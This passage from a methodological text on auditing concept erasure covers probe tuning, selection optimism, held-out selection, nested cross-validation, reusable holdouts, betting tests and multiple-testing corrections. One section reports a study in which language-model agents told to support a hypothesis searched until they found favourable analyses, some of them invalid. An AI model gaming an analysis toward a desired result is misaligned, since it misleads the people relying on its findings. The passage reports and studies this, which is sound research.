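An auditor who hopes to report "erased" can tune probes thoroughly before erasure and hardly at all afterwards, by reusing the best settings for the original vectors on the erased ones. This can hide information that remains, even though keeping the settings fixed means that only the vectors change. Almost any probe can predict gender from the original vectors, so tuning hardly matters there. Whatever remains after erasure is likely to be fainter and nonlinear, and may need different settings. If the old settings give 52% accuracy on the erased vectors and better ones would give 60%, part of the reported drop in accuracy comes from poor tuning rather than erasure.

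An auditor who hopes to report "leaky" can keep trying probes until one passes the test. If each new probe has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the first lucky pass takes 20 probes on average. Changing only the random seed may be enough to produce a pass, as the spread between seeds in the syntax study suggests.

Even honest auditors can try more probe settings before erasure than after it. When a probe scores 50% on unedited vectors, they suspect a bug, so they check the code and try other settings, but they take the same score after erasure as success and move on.

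### Tuning on shuffled brain data

Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, measured how much tuning can improve a classifier's apparent performance when the data contain no signal. They used scalp recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 volunteers who had watched rapid streams of letters, each containing one or two digits. Classifiers had to tell from the recordings whether a trial had contained one digit or two. The researchers shuffled the labels within each volunteer, so no classifier could genuinely tell the two kinds of trial apart.

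In each run they put 12 volunteers in a tuning set and the other 12 in a "lock box", which played no part in tuning. They tried 40 classifiers on the tuning set: linear discriminant analysis and three types of support vector machine, each with ten strengths of regularisation. They scored each classifier by its AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, averaged over many pairs of moments in the recording, and picked the one with the highest score. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new shuffles and splits.

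The winning classifiers averaged 0.516 on the tuning sets and 0.500 in the lock boxes. Cross-validation had kept each classifier's training and test trials apart, so the 0.016 excess came from the choice among classifiers. The excess was a little over one standard deviation of the lock-box scores, whereas forty independent classifiers would have produced about 2.2, so the classifiers here were probably strongly correlated.

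Even a small average excess can yield a convincing individual result. The researchers picked out one run in which the winning classifier seemed to detect the number of digits long after they had appeared, a pattern that memory researchers look for. The result passed a significance test that corrected for the many time points tested but not for the 40 classifiers. The same settings gave no significant result in the lock box.

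Linear methods made up half of the 40 classifiers but won 679 of the 1,000 runs. An exploratory analysis suggested that their scores varied more, which made them more likely to come first and also more likely to come last. An auditor who finds that linear probes do best on erased vectors could be seeing the same effect.

A second experiment tuned one classifier step by step on each of 16 shuffled datasets. The researchers tried ten sets of weights for 64 frequency bands of the signal, kept the best set, made ten random variations of it, and continued this way for 400 rounds. By the end, the classifier was significantly better than chance on all 16 tuning sets but on only one of the 16 lock boxes, about the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level.

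For the significance test in the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels again, 1,000 times. Each time, they retrained the classifier with the final weights but did not repeat the 400 rounds that had produced those weights. The test therefore treated the weights as if they had been fixed in advance. An auditor who shuffles labels only for the winning probe makes the same mistake.

### A main setting chosen after a sweep

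Researchers rarely report this kind of choice in published probing work, but Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) do in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a language model's activations while it read one of nine numbered sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations. For their main results, they used a single setting, in which they made the alteration at layer 0 with four times the typical size of an activation and applied the probe at layer 24. They say they chose this setting after inspecting a sweep over layers and strengths.

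Rubin and colleagues report that in that setting the fully trained base model, OLMo 3 32B, answers correctly 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. Chance is 11.1%, so selection can't explain either figure, but it could affect the gap between them. When the alteration enters at layer 6 instead, they report that the model's accuracy is only 37.7%, so the choice of setting largely determines how well the model seems to report on its own activations.

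For one comparison with an untrained network, they chose the probe's layer using two random seeds and scored the probe on the third. This selected layer 60 in all three rotations, whereas the main results use layer 24. They warn against treating the three scores as independent experiments, because the scores reuse the same seeds.

### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means recording a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. For an erasure audit, the plan would specify the choice in every row of the table above. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing one primary metric in advance and writing down the rules for discarding runs. Researchers should never discard a run because of its score, and should report how many they discarded.

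An auditor can plan to train all 38,400 candidates instead of a single probe, and specify in the plan how they will correct the best probe's score. The search is then as wide as before, but its size is known and it no longer depends on the results.

Gelman and Loken describe a replication by Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who had found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and analysed it by a predetermined plan. They had estimated the chance of a significant result at over 99%, but the p-value was 0.59.

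Preregistration prevents the auditor from adapting the probes to what they find in the data. Hosseini and colleagues suggest blind analysis as a partial remedy. The researcher scrambles the labels, adds an artificial signal to some of the data and tunes the method to detect it, then fixes the settings and restores the real labels. An auditor could do this by planting a faint trace of a made-up concept in the erased vectors, although this trace may not resemble what an eraser leaves behind.

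Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration would suit most of their own research. They say that their most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that a plan means little when researchers already know a public dataset well. The second objection applies to *Bias in Bios*. Researchers have tested erasers on it for years, so anyone planning a new audit of it already knows roughly which probes succeed.

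Some discoveries are also impossible to plan. A statistician commenting on Gelman's post recalled a tumour study whose results depended strongly on the weekday of the biopsy. Laboratory staff processed most samples the next day, but Friday's samples stayed in the freezer until Monday. An auditor might similarly notice that gender leaks only from very short biographies. That pattern would be worth reporting as exploratory and then testing on new biographies.

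A preregistered plan prevents the auditor from stopping at a convenient moment, but it doesn't make the probes stronger, which further limits how well it can support a claim that a concept is absent. An auditor who preregisters only logistic regression will probably confirm that LEACE works, but will learn nothing about whether an MLP can still recover the concept.

### A log of every probe

A search log lists every probe the auditor trained, with its data, settings, seed and score. It should include pilot runs and failures. Readers can use the log to see how many probes the best one was chosen from, and can repeat the same search on shuffled labels to correct the best score.

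Hosseini and colleagues note that researchers usually leave the tuning stage out of their methods sections, so readers can't tell whether the results depend on it. In an informal survey of classification studies in neuroscience, they rarely found documented precautions.

However, a log contains only what the auditor ran. In the example of the two token positions, the log would have one entry, because the auditor rejected the other position after looking at a plot. A log is most useful alongside a plan, which shows what the auditor intended before seeing any data.

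### Reporting all defensible paths

Gelman recommends presenting all relevant comparisons rather than preregistering a single one or applying a correction to the most extreme. Ideally, they would be combined in a multilevel model, which pulls each noisy estimate towards those of similar comparisons. Multiverse analysis follows the same idea: the researcher lists every defensible option at each step, runs all the combinations and reports the distribution of results. For the audit, this would mean publishing all 38,400 scores and showing how they change with position, layer, probe and metric.

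Such a display would show whether a high score is isolated. If one MLP at layer 17 scores 60% while its neighbours and its other seeds score about 50%, luck is a likely explanation. If every MLP from layer 12 to layer 20 scores about 57%, a leak is more believable, although errors shared by all these probes could still raise their scores.

The share of paths that find a leak is much less informative, because it depends on which probes the auditor put in the grid. Suppose an eraser defeats all linear probes and no MLPs. If the grid has three linear families and one MLP family, 75% of its paths would find no leak, but with one linear family and three MLP families, only 25% would. In both cases the absence claim is false for any class that includes the MLPs. A multilevel model has a related weakness, since it could shrink the estimate for one truly strong probe towards the estimates for the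 many weak ones.

Researchers also have to justify which analysis choices they count as defensible. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an argument by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most multiverse analyses fail to do this, and that an uncurated one can become an analytic "black hole". In an audit, thousands of badly trained probes could obscure the results of a few good ones.

### When AI agents run the analysis

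Language-model agents can now automate such searches. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four 2025 language models to run 4,946 complete analyses. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. It then prepared the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report without human help. Some prompts were neutral, while others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two more asked for analyses that would support the hypothesis, and the stronger one openly encouraged p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant.

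Agents given the strongest of these prompts supported the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. Describing the hypothesis as plausible made little difference on its own. Most of the shift came from telling agents to search.

Another agent checked every transcript for invalid methods and rejected a third of the analyses. It rejected 57% of those run with the strongest prompt and 23% of those run with the neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. The checker ran on one of the four models under study, and Bertran and colleagues say it is still an open question how to evaluate such checkers.

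None of the tasks involved probes, but the instruction "find any remaining trace of gender" resembles the prompts that had the largest effect. It suits an absence claim, which calls for the strongest probe available, but for a presence claim the auditor has to correct the winning score for everything the agent tried. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Rerunning the same prompt also matters, because agents make different choices each time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that many evaluations of language models consider the best performance and not the spread.

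Agents also leave a more complete record than people usually do, because their transcripts contain the code they ran and the intermediate results, including abandoned attempts. The written reports are less complete. Balaji and colleagues used language models to extract the analysis choices from the code of 204 of Bertran's runs and 19 human teams, all of which studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They could recover about 64% of the agents' choices and 53% of the human teams' from the reports alone. Between 7% and 9% of choices appeared in the code but not in the text.

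A checklist written in advance would also have missed many choices. Bertran and colleagues had 21 categories for the agents' decisions, but a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues found 17 choices that many analyses faced and on which they differed. Of these, how to estimate the standard errors was the most closely associated with the verdict, and a short report might well omit it.

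In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants who were shown AI-generated analyses rarely thought of specific alternatives. Those who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, relied on it too heavily. When participants saw several, their conclusions were closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing a sample of three, so a readable selection from a search log may help a reader more than the full list.

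Agents can also test whether a published description is complete. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them make the remaining choices themselves. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. The same test would suit an erasure audit. If agents who follow the audit's description obtain best scores ranging from 52% to 60%, the description omits choices that affect the verdict.

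## Choosing the probe on some data and scoring it on other data

Selection optimism arises because the auditor uses the same 400 biographies to pick the winning probe and to score it. If the auditor picks the winner on some biographies and scores it on others, a lucky score on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. An erasure audit needs more care, because it uses labelled data for four jobs: fitting the eraser, training the probes, selecting one and scoring it. Using the same examples for any two of these jobs can distort the result.

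### Four jobs for the data

| Jobs that share examples | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Training and scoring probes | Memorised labels count as a leak |
| Training and selecting probes | The probe that memorises best wins |
| Selecting and scoring a probe | The score includes selection optimism |
| Fitting the eraser and training probes | Linear probes have nothing to learn from, even if new data still leak |
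| Fitting the eraser and selecting a probe | Linear probes score near chance and lose to other families, whatever their true accuracy |
| Fitting the eraser and scoring a probe | Linear probes score near chance, or below it if the eraser also used their training examples |

LEACE gives men and women the same mean vector only on the data used to fit it, which causes the problems with the eraser. He et al. tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling, by applying LEACE to the representations of four image models. Linear probes trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as expected. On photographs of other people, the average AUROC was 0.538 to 0.554 for linear probes and 0.863 to 0.903 for MLPs.

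Linear probes beat chance on new photographs because LEACE estimates the direction to remove from a finite sample. After whitening, each coordinate of the estimated difference between the means of two equally large groups has a variance of about 4/n, where n is the total number of photographs. Over d coordinates, the errors have a combined length of about 2√(d/n). LEACE removes the estimated direction, so a remnant of roughly this length survives, however strong the concept was originally. He and colleagues also found that the squared length of the remnant scales with d/n. They fitted LEACE to about 93,000 photographs at a time, each represented by 768 numbers, so the remnant would be about 0.18 standard deviations long. A linear probe aligned exactly with the remnant would have an AUROC of 0.55, close to what they measured. The match is only rough because many of the attributes are rare,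 which makes the remnant longer, and no real probe aligns with it exactly.

To measure this remnant, He and colleagues divided the data into five folds and scored probes on one fold at a time. They split the people in the other four folds into a large group for fitting the eraser and a small group for training and selecting probes. If they had trained the linear probes on the data used to fit the eraser, the audit would have missed the remnant.

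An engineer often supplies an eraser that is already fitted. The auditor then has only three jobs, but still needs to know which examples the engineer used to fit the eraser. With a public dataset such as *Bias in Bios*, the engineer and the auditor may easily have used the same examples.

### Why a linear probe can score below chance

Suppose the engineer fits LEACE to 2,000 biographies, and the auditor then runs five-fold cross-validation on the same 2,000. Each round trains on 1,600 biographies and tests on 400, with equal numbers of men and women in both parts. Let Δ_train be the women's mean vector minus the men's in the training part, and Δ_test the same difference in the test part. The difference over all the biographies is the average of the two, weighted by size, and LEACE has made it zero:

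n_train Δ_train + n_test Δ_test = 0

Therefore

Δ_test = −(n_train / n_test) Δ_train

If the women average 0.1 higher than the men on some coordinate in the training part, they must average 0.4 lower in the test part.

On average, a linear probe with weights w scores the women in the training part w·Δ_train higher than the men. If logistic regression fits the training data better than a constant does, this gap must be positive, by the same use of Jensen's inequality as in the proof about linear guardedness. In the test part the gap is w·Δ_test, which is four times as large and has the opposite sign, so the probe scores the women there lower than the men on average. This happens even when the vectors contain no information about gender, because the means of any two finite groups differ a little by chance.

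The effect can be large. Suppose the vectors have d independent coordinates with equal variance, and the probe simply uses Δ_train as its weights. Its expected accuracy in the test part is then about

Φ(−√(d · n_train / (n_test · n)))

With d = 768 and n = 2,000, this is 11%. It rises to 35% with 20,000 biographies and to 46.5% with the 397,340 in *Bias in Bios*. Real vectors would give different figures, because their coordinates have unequal variances and are correlated.

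An accuracy of 11% is also informative, because someone who knew the gender of the 1,600 training subjects could reverse the probe's predictions and be right about 89% of the other 400. The eraser creates this information because it was fitted using the labels of the 400 test biographies. This is a risk for anyone who publishes the same vectors they used to fit the eraser, but it doesn't extend to new biographies.

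Neuroscientists have seen the same effect. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size, because men have larger brains on average. They used regression to remove the part of each feature that brain size explained. When they did this on the whole dataset before cross-validation, many of their classifiers scored significantly below chance.

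Snoek and colleagues then simulated data without any signal. Accuracy fell as they added features and as the controlled variable became more closely correlated with the label. With 1,000 features and a controlled variable identical to the label, accuracy was 0%. In that case the regression gives both groups the same mean, just as LEACE does, so the derivation above explains the result. They attribute the drop to a shift between the training and test data, in which a feature that correlates positively with the label in training correlates negatively in testing.

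Their remedy is to fit the regression on the training folds alone and apply it to both the training and test folds. This brought accuracy back to chance in the simulations and gave above-chance results on the real scans. *Family lexicon*, a later study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, used the same procedure. With LEACE, refitting the eraser on each set of training folds would stop linear probes from scoring below chance, but it would also leave them nothing to learn from, so the eraser needs to be fitted on examples that the probes don't use.

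The bias can also produce a false claim of absence. In 2013 Todd and colleagues reported that brain activity no longer predicted which rule a person was following after they regressed out reaction times over the whole dataset. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias may explain this result. A later study that controlled for reaction times in another way found widespread signals. An erasure audit could make the same mistake, because the downward bias can offset a real leak and bring the score close to 50%, which looks like successful erasure.

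Preparing the whole dataset in advance can also raise scores. Snoek and colleagues dropped people from the sample until brain size was nearly uncorrelated with gender, which left 117 of 217 people in one version of the data. Accuracy often rose, because the people they dropped tended to be hard to classify. In a simulated example chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier misclassified 75% of the dropped cases and 20% of the others. An auditor who discards biographies until men and women have the same mix of occupations could inflate the measured leak in the same way.

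*The same analysis approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends running the identical analysis on control data and simulated data, which can catch errors in both directions. An auditor could replace the original vectors with random numbers and repeat every step from fitting the eraser to scoring the probe. An average accuracy well above or below 50% over several such runs would mean that two of the steps share examples.

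### Held-out selection

In the simplest form of held-out selection, the auditor splits the 400 scoring biographies into two halves:

1. Train all 1,280 candidate probes on the training biographies.
2. Score them on the first 200 biographies and pick the highest scorer.
3. Score that probe, and no other, on the remaining 200.

The second half of the data isn't used to choose the probe, so on those 200 biographies the winner can be treated as if it had been chosen in advance. An ordinary test or confidence interval is therefore valid, however many candidates there were and however correlated their scores were. If the erasure was perfect, the winner's score will be significant at the 5% level in about 5% of audits.

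Scoring the probe on only half the data makes the estimate of its accuracy less precise. The standard error of an accuracy near one half is 0.035 with 200 biographies, compared with 0.025 with all 400. If every probe has a true accuracy of 55%, a test at the 5% level detects the leak 36% of the time, compared with 64% for a probe chosen in advance and scored on all 400.

Having fewer biographies also makes the choice of probe worse. Suppose one probe has a true accuracy of 60% and the other 1,279 guess independently. The 60% probe would score highest about 75% of the time on 400 biographies, but only about 32% of the time on 200. Otherwise, the auditor selects a probe that is only guessing. Held-out selection therefore makes it easier to conclude wrongly that a concept is absent. When data are scarce, the auditor may do better to score every candidate on all 400 biographies and correct the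 highest score by repeating the search on shuffled labels.

He et al. encountered this problem when they used 19,237 chest X-rays to test whether erased representations still revealed a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The data for selecting probes contained only 1 to 9 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to compare probes within that group. They therefore chose the probe that performed best across all patients, which was sometimes logistic regression rather than an MLP. For two of their three models, the selected probes had average AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnoses, while the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

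### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every example contribute to the final score. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, describe it as two loops, one inside the other. With 2,000 biographies that played no part in fitting the eraser, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 400 biographies as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the other 1,600 into five inner folds of 320. Train every candidate on four inner folds and score it on the fifth, then rotate the folds and average the five scores.
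3. Pick the candidate with the highest average, retrain it on all 1,600 and score it on the outer test fold.
4. Repeat the first three steps with each of the other four outer folds, and average the five final scores.

The final average uses all 2,000 biographies, and no biography is used both to select a probe and to score it. The drawback is computing time, since the inner loops train each of the 1,280 candidates 25 times, or 32,000 probes in all. Varoquaux and colleagues found that sensible default settings can do better than tuned ones, especially for classifiers that use all the features. Using defaults would avoid most of this training, but defaults that suit ordinary vectors may work poorly on erased ones.

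The five outer folds may select five different probes, so the average score measures the search as a whole, not any particular layer or probe. This is enough to support a presence claim, because the search cannot beat chance on new data unless at least one of the probes it selects does.

Some studies use a version that takes less computation, in which the loops are not fully separate. *Character Information in Language Models*, which tested whether probes can predict properties such as a word's last letter, divided its data into three folds. To score the first fold, it chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the second and third. But the probes scored on the second fold had trained on the first and third, so labels from the first fold influenced the choice of layer, as the paper acknowledges. This influence is indirect and probably small with 12 layers to choose from, but it could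 grow in a search over many flexible probes.

### Repeated splits

The score from a single split into halves depends partly on chance. The auditor can reduce this variation by splitting the 400 biographies at random many times, selecting a probe on one half and scoring it on the other each time, and averaging the scores. Varoquaux and colleagues prefer repeated random splits to leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time and gives unstable estimates. They recommend leaving out 10% to 20% of the data in each round.

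Repeating the split doesn't add biographies, however. If an auditor makes 200 splits and divides the standard deviation of the 200 scores by √200, the result measures only how much the average depends on the random splits. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, gives this caution about its own 200 splits. Another 400 biographies might give quite a different average. Varoquaux and colleagues found that cross-validated accuracies in brain imaging typically have confidence intervals of about 10%.

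For choosing among prompts, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a protocol that estimates this larger uncertainty. The protocol fixes a shortlist of candidates after the search, repeatedly splits the test items into some for selection and some for scoring, and recomputes the average with random weights on the items. The spread of the reweighted averages shows how much the result depends on which items were in the test. The guarantee treats the shortlist as fixed. If an auditor had used the same 400 biographies to cut 1,280 probes to 20, all 20 would already have inflated scores on both halves of every split.

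### Keeping related examples together

Random splitting assumes that the examples are unrelated. If the same person has biographies on three websites, a random split may put two in the training data and the third in the test data. A probe can then predict the label from details specific to that person, without learning anything general about gender. The same can happen when researchers generate sentences from templates and change only a name or an occupation. Splitting by person or by template avoids this by keeping related examples on the same side. He et al. kept each person's photographs together and each patient's X-rays together.

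A random split can make a probe's score misleadingly high. In early work on the character probes, which used about 100 words, a probe for a word's most frequent letter scored 1.000 under random splits because the same words appeared in training and testing. Keeping each word on one side of the split lowered the score to 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the most common letter. That score was misleadingly low because only about 26 words remained for training. With 6,000 words available and the same separation, the probe scored 0.845, against a majority baseline of 0.256. The experiments also differed in the number of examples and the layers tested, so the figures do not isolate the effect of splitting, but they do show that splitting by group requires enough groups for training.

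The auditor also has to choose the right kind of group. Language models break many words into smaller pieces, and the last piece of a test word could still appear in the training words. The probes may therefore predict last letters well partly because the same pieces appeared in training.

Related examples also give a less precise estimate of a probe's accuracy than the same number of unrelated ones. If each person contributes m biographies, and the probe's correctness on any two of them has correlation ρ, the variance of its measured accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for unrelated examples. With four biographies per person and a correlation of 0.5, 400 biographies give the same precision as 160 unrelated ones.

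*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter for a significance test. One experiment on a language model produced 240 measurements from 12 pairs of demographic groups. Treating the measurements as separate gave a p-value of 0.0027, while treating each pair as one unit gave 0.019. The larger value was no longer significant after correction for the 24 tests in the set.

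### How large the optimism is in practice

Comparing a winner's score on the selection data with its score on held-out data directly measures selection optimism. *SOTA or Luck?* made this comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which developers compare language models. On average, the winning model scored 1.96 percentage points higher on the 250 tasks used to pick it than on the other 250. The standard error of an accuracy on 250 tasks is at most 3.2 points, so the optimism was modest. A correction based on resampling the selection tasks reduced the average error to 0.18 points.

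The optimism of 0.001 to 0.019 in the character study is also below the theoretical maximum of 0.029, which assumes 800 examples per task and 12 equally good layers with independent scores. Correlated scores and real differences between layers would both reduce the optimism. It did not consistently grow with model depth, but every model had 12 probed layers, so deeper models did not have more layers to choose from.

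Robbani found much larger drops in a search over 1,089 locations in the language model Mistral 7B. Most of the locations (1,024) were attention heads, the components that move information between words. Robbani tested whether the distances between the model's representations of demographic groups match the distances between those groups' answers in real surveys. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 means the two sets of distances have the same order. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's score fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 with held-out selection. For groups defined by race and religion, the best score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

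The ranges come from selecting the head on three wordings of the prompt and scoring it on a fourth, and from selecting it on half the groups and scoring it on the rest. The drop isn't all selection optimism, because a new wording can lower the score of a head chosen in advance. But the larger drop for race and religion fits the theory, which predicts more optimism when no candidate is clearly ahead. In 200 random divisions of the groups, no head came first more than 22 times for race and religion, while one head came first 87 times for religion and party.

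Held-out selection can also show whether a new kind of probe is worth adding to a search. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They started with five standard families of probe, each with 10 hyperparameter settings. On each of 113 classification tasks, they picked the probe with the highest AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on test data. They then added the sparse autoencoder probes to the pool and repeated the selection.

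Kantamneni and colleagues' selection procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, yet average test performance fell slightly. If they had chosen by test score, adding candidates could never have lowered the result, because the maximum of a larger set is at least as high. They warn that choosing from many sparse-autoencoder probes by test score could make these probes seem better than the standard ones. They did use average test scores in a preliminary step to decide which autoencoders to include, but any bias from this would have favoured the new probes, so it can't explain why they failed to help.

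Choosing a probe by its validation score works only if the validation data resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues abandoned this method in two experiments, one with deliberately corrupted validation labels and one with test data from a different distribution. An auditor who chooses a probe on long biographies and scores it on short ones may pick a poor probe.

### Using the held-out data more than once

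The guarantee of held-out selection holds only if the auditor uses the held-out data once. Suppose the winner scores 51% on the held-out half, and the auditor then tries another family of probes and scores its winner on the same 200 biographies. The auditor is now using the held-out biographies for selection. After ten such rounds, if every winner is guessing and their scores are independent, the highest held-out score is expected to be 55.4%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one winner passes a 5% test.

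Researchers can also choose and score on the same data informally. Robbani tested one attention head as if it had been chosen in advance, but had first noticed it because it kept ranking in the top ten in the same data. Robbani acknowledges this and points to a second family of models in which a head at a different location plays a similar role.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offer a way to reuse held-out data safely, after first showing how badly ordinary reuse can fail. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by more than 1/√n (here 0.01) in each, and combined up to 500 of them in a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored about 63% on the held-out data, although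 no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Each selected variable had a held-out correlation of only about 0.015 with the label, but combining 500 of these chance correlations was enough to produce the high score.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as the accuracy of a probe, and the algorithm does the following:

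1. Compute the quantity on data the analyst can see and on the held-out data.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, return the value from the visible data.
3. Otherwise return the held-out value with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Refuse further questions once the budget reaches zero.

The analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out examples when the values agree, and the noise hides the influence of any single example when they disagree. This makes it hard for the analyst to fit later choices to chance patterns in the held-out data. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout, the algorithm correctly reported about 50% accuracy for the final classifier.

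In an audit, the visible data should be the selection biographies, not the training ones. An MLP that has memorised its training examples would score near 100% on them, so every question about it would exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

The guarantee also requires far more data than the example audit has. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the budget can be about n²τ⁴, where n is the number of held-out examples and τ is the error that the auditor will tolerate in an answer. If τ is 5 percentage points, the budget is 1 for 400 biographies and 10,000 for 40,000 biographies.

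### Betting on each label before seeing it

An auditor can also avoid a fixed split between selection and scoring data by revealing the labels one at a time. Before seeing each label, the auditor commits to a prediction from any probe and stakes a share λ of a notional fortune, which starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies the fortune by 1 + λ, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ. Before the next label, the auditor may add the biography to the training data, retrain, switch to another layer or change the stake.

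If no probe beats chance, each prediction has at most a 50% chance of being right, whatever happened before. The expected factor is then at most 1, and so is the expected fortune at any later time. This makes the fortune an e-value, which is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore stays valid if an auditor keeps collecting biographies until the fortune reaches 20, then stops and reports a leak at the 5% level.

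Alpay and Alpay (2026) use this approach in *AccretionLink* to test whether a classifier can infer people's private attributes from selected posts. They fix the predictions for each profile before revealing that profile's labels. Their classifier never changes, but the mathematics would still hold if it did, as long as each prediction and stake were fixed before the label was known.

Their method also deals with two complications that would arise in an erasure audit. If exactly 200 of the 400 biographies are about women, the labels are not independent, since the other 399 determine the last one. Alpay and Alpay therefore compare the probability the classifier gives the true label with that label's share among the labels still hidden. They also average the evidence from related predictions about one profile and multiply only across profiles, so that one unusual person can't count several times.

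This flexibility reduces statistical power. With the best stake, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% needs about 149 biographies on average to reach a fortune of 20, and one with a true accuracy of 55% needs about 598. With 400 biographies and a true accuracy of 55%, betting detects the leak roughly 40% of the time, compared with 64% for a conventional test of a probe chosen in advance.

If the auditor doesn't know which probe to trust, they can divide the starting fortune equally among all 1,280 and bet on each separately. The total is still an e-value. If one probe has an accuracy of 60% and the bets on the others lose everything, the share bet on that probe must grow by a factor of 25,600, which takes about 504 biographies instead of 149. The number of extra biographies grows with the logarithm of the number of probes, so doubling the number of probes adds only about 34.

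The engineer still has to fit the eraser on separate data. If the engineer used the hidden labels to fit it, an auditor could win by betting against a linear probe, even if the erasure would be perfect on new biographies. If the auditor's fortune doesn't grow, that doesn't support a claim that the concept is absent, because the auditor may have bet on weak probes.

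## Correcting significance tests for the search over layers and probes

Held-out selection leaves the auditor only half of the scoring data for the final test. The alternative is to score all 1,280 probes on all 400 biographies and set a higher accuracy threshold for the best one. When the auditor tests one probe chosen in advance at the 5% level, an accuracy above 54.1% counts as evidence that gender is present. The simplest correction raises this threshold to 57.4% for the best of 32 probes and to about 59.9% for the best of 1,280. A correction that accounts for the similarity between probes can often set a lower threshold with the same protection against false findings.

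### Is the concept anywhere, or at which layers?

One successful probe is enough to support a presence claim. The opposite claim, which statisticians call the global null hypothesis, is that none of the 1,280 probes can beat chance. An auditor who rejects the global null can say that the erased vectors still contain information about gender, but not in which layers. An engineer who wants to repair the eraser needs to know which layers, and must therefore test 32 null hypotheses, one for each layer.

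An auditor who tests several hypotheses can control more than one kind of error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. If the auditor keeps it at 5%, at most one audit in 20 will name one or more layers that don't leak. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero when an audit has no findings. If the auditor keeps this rate at 5%, a long list of layers may well contain a mistake, but on average no more than 5% of the list is wrong.

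The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal when no layer leaks, because every layer the auditor flags is then a mistake. Controlling either rate is therefore enough to test whether the concept remains in any layer. The rates differ when some layers leak, so the choice between them matters when the auditor wants to know which layers those are. An engineer who will re-examine every flagged layer can tolerate a few false alarms and may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which misses fewer leaks. Someone who publishes a claim about a specific layer, such as layer 17, should control the family-wise rate.

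Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing* that keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% does not make 95% of reported findings correct, though people often read it that way. If an eraser is perfect, every reported leak is false, even if auditors rarely report one.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

All three methods start from a p-value for each of m hypotheses. Bonferroni's method rejects the hypotheses whose p-values are at most α/m, where α is the error rate the auditor will accept. Each true null hypothesis has a probability of at most α/m of being rejected. The probability of rejecting at least one of them is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most α. The p-values don't need to be independent.

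For 32 probes, the significance threshold α/m is 0.05/32, or 0.0016, and a guessing probe must score 2.95 standard errors above chance to reach it. For 1,280 probes, the threshold falls to 0.000039 and the required score rises to 3.95 standard errors.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, as Bonferroni's does, but compares the next smallest with the slightly easier threshold α/(m − 1), and so on. It rejects hypotheses in this order until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The probability of rejecting any true hypothesis is still at most α. To see why, suppose that N of the hypotheses are true. By Bonferroni's argument, all N of their p-values exceed α/N with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, Holm's method has rejected only false hypotheses when it first reaches a true one, so at least N hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most α/N. The method therefore stops without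 rejecting a true hypothesis.

Holm's method always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's, but sometimes it rejects no more. Hemerik tested which of 279 predictors were related to house prices in Ames, Iowa. Bonferroni's method rejected 36 null hypotheses. This raised Holm's threshold from 0.00018 to 0.00021, but the next smallest p-value was 0.00024, so Holm's method rejected the same 36.

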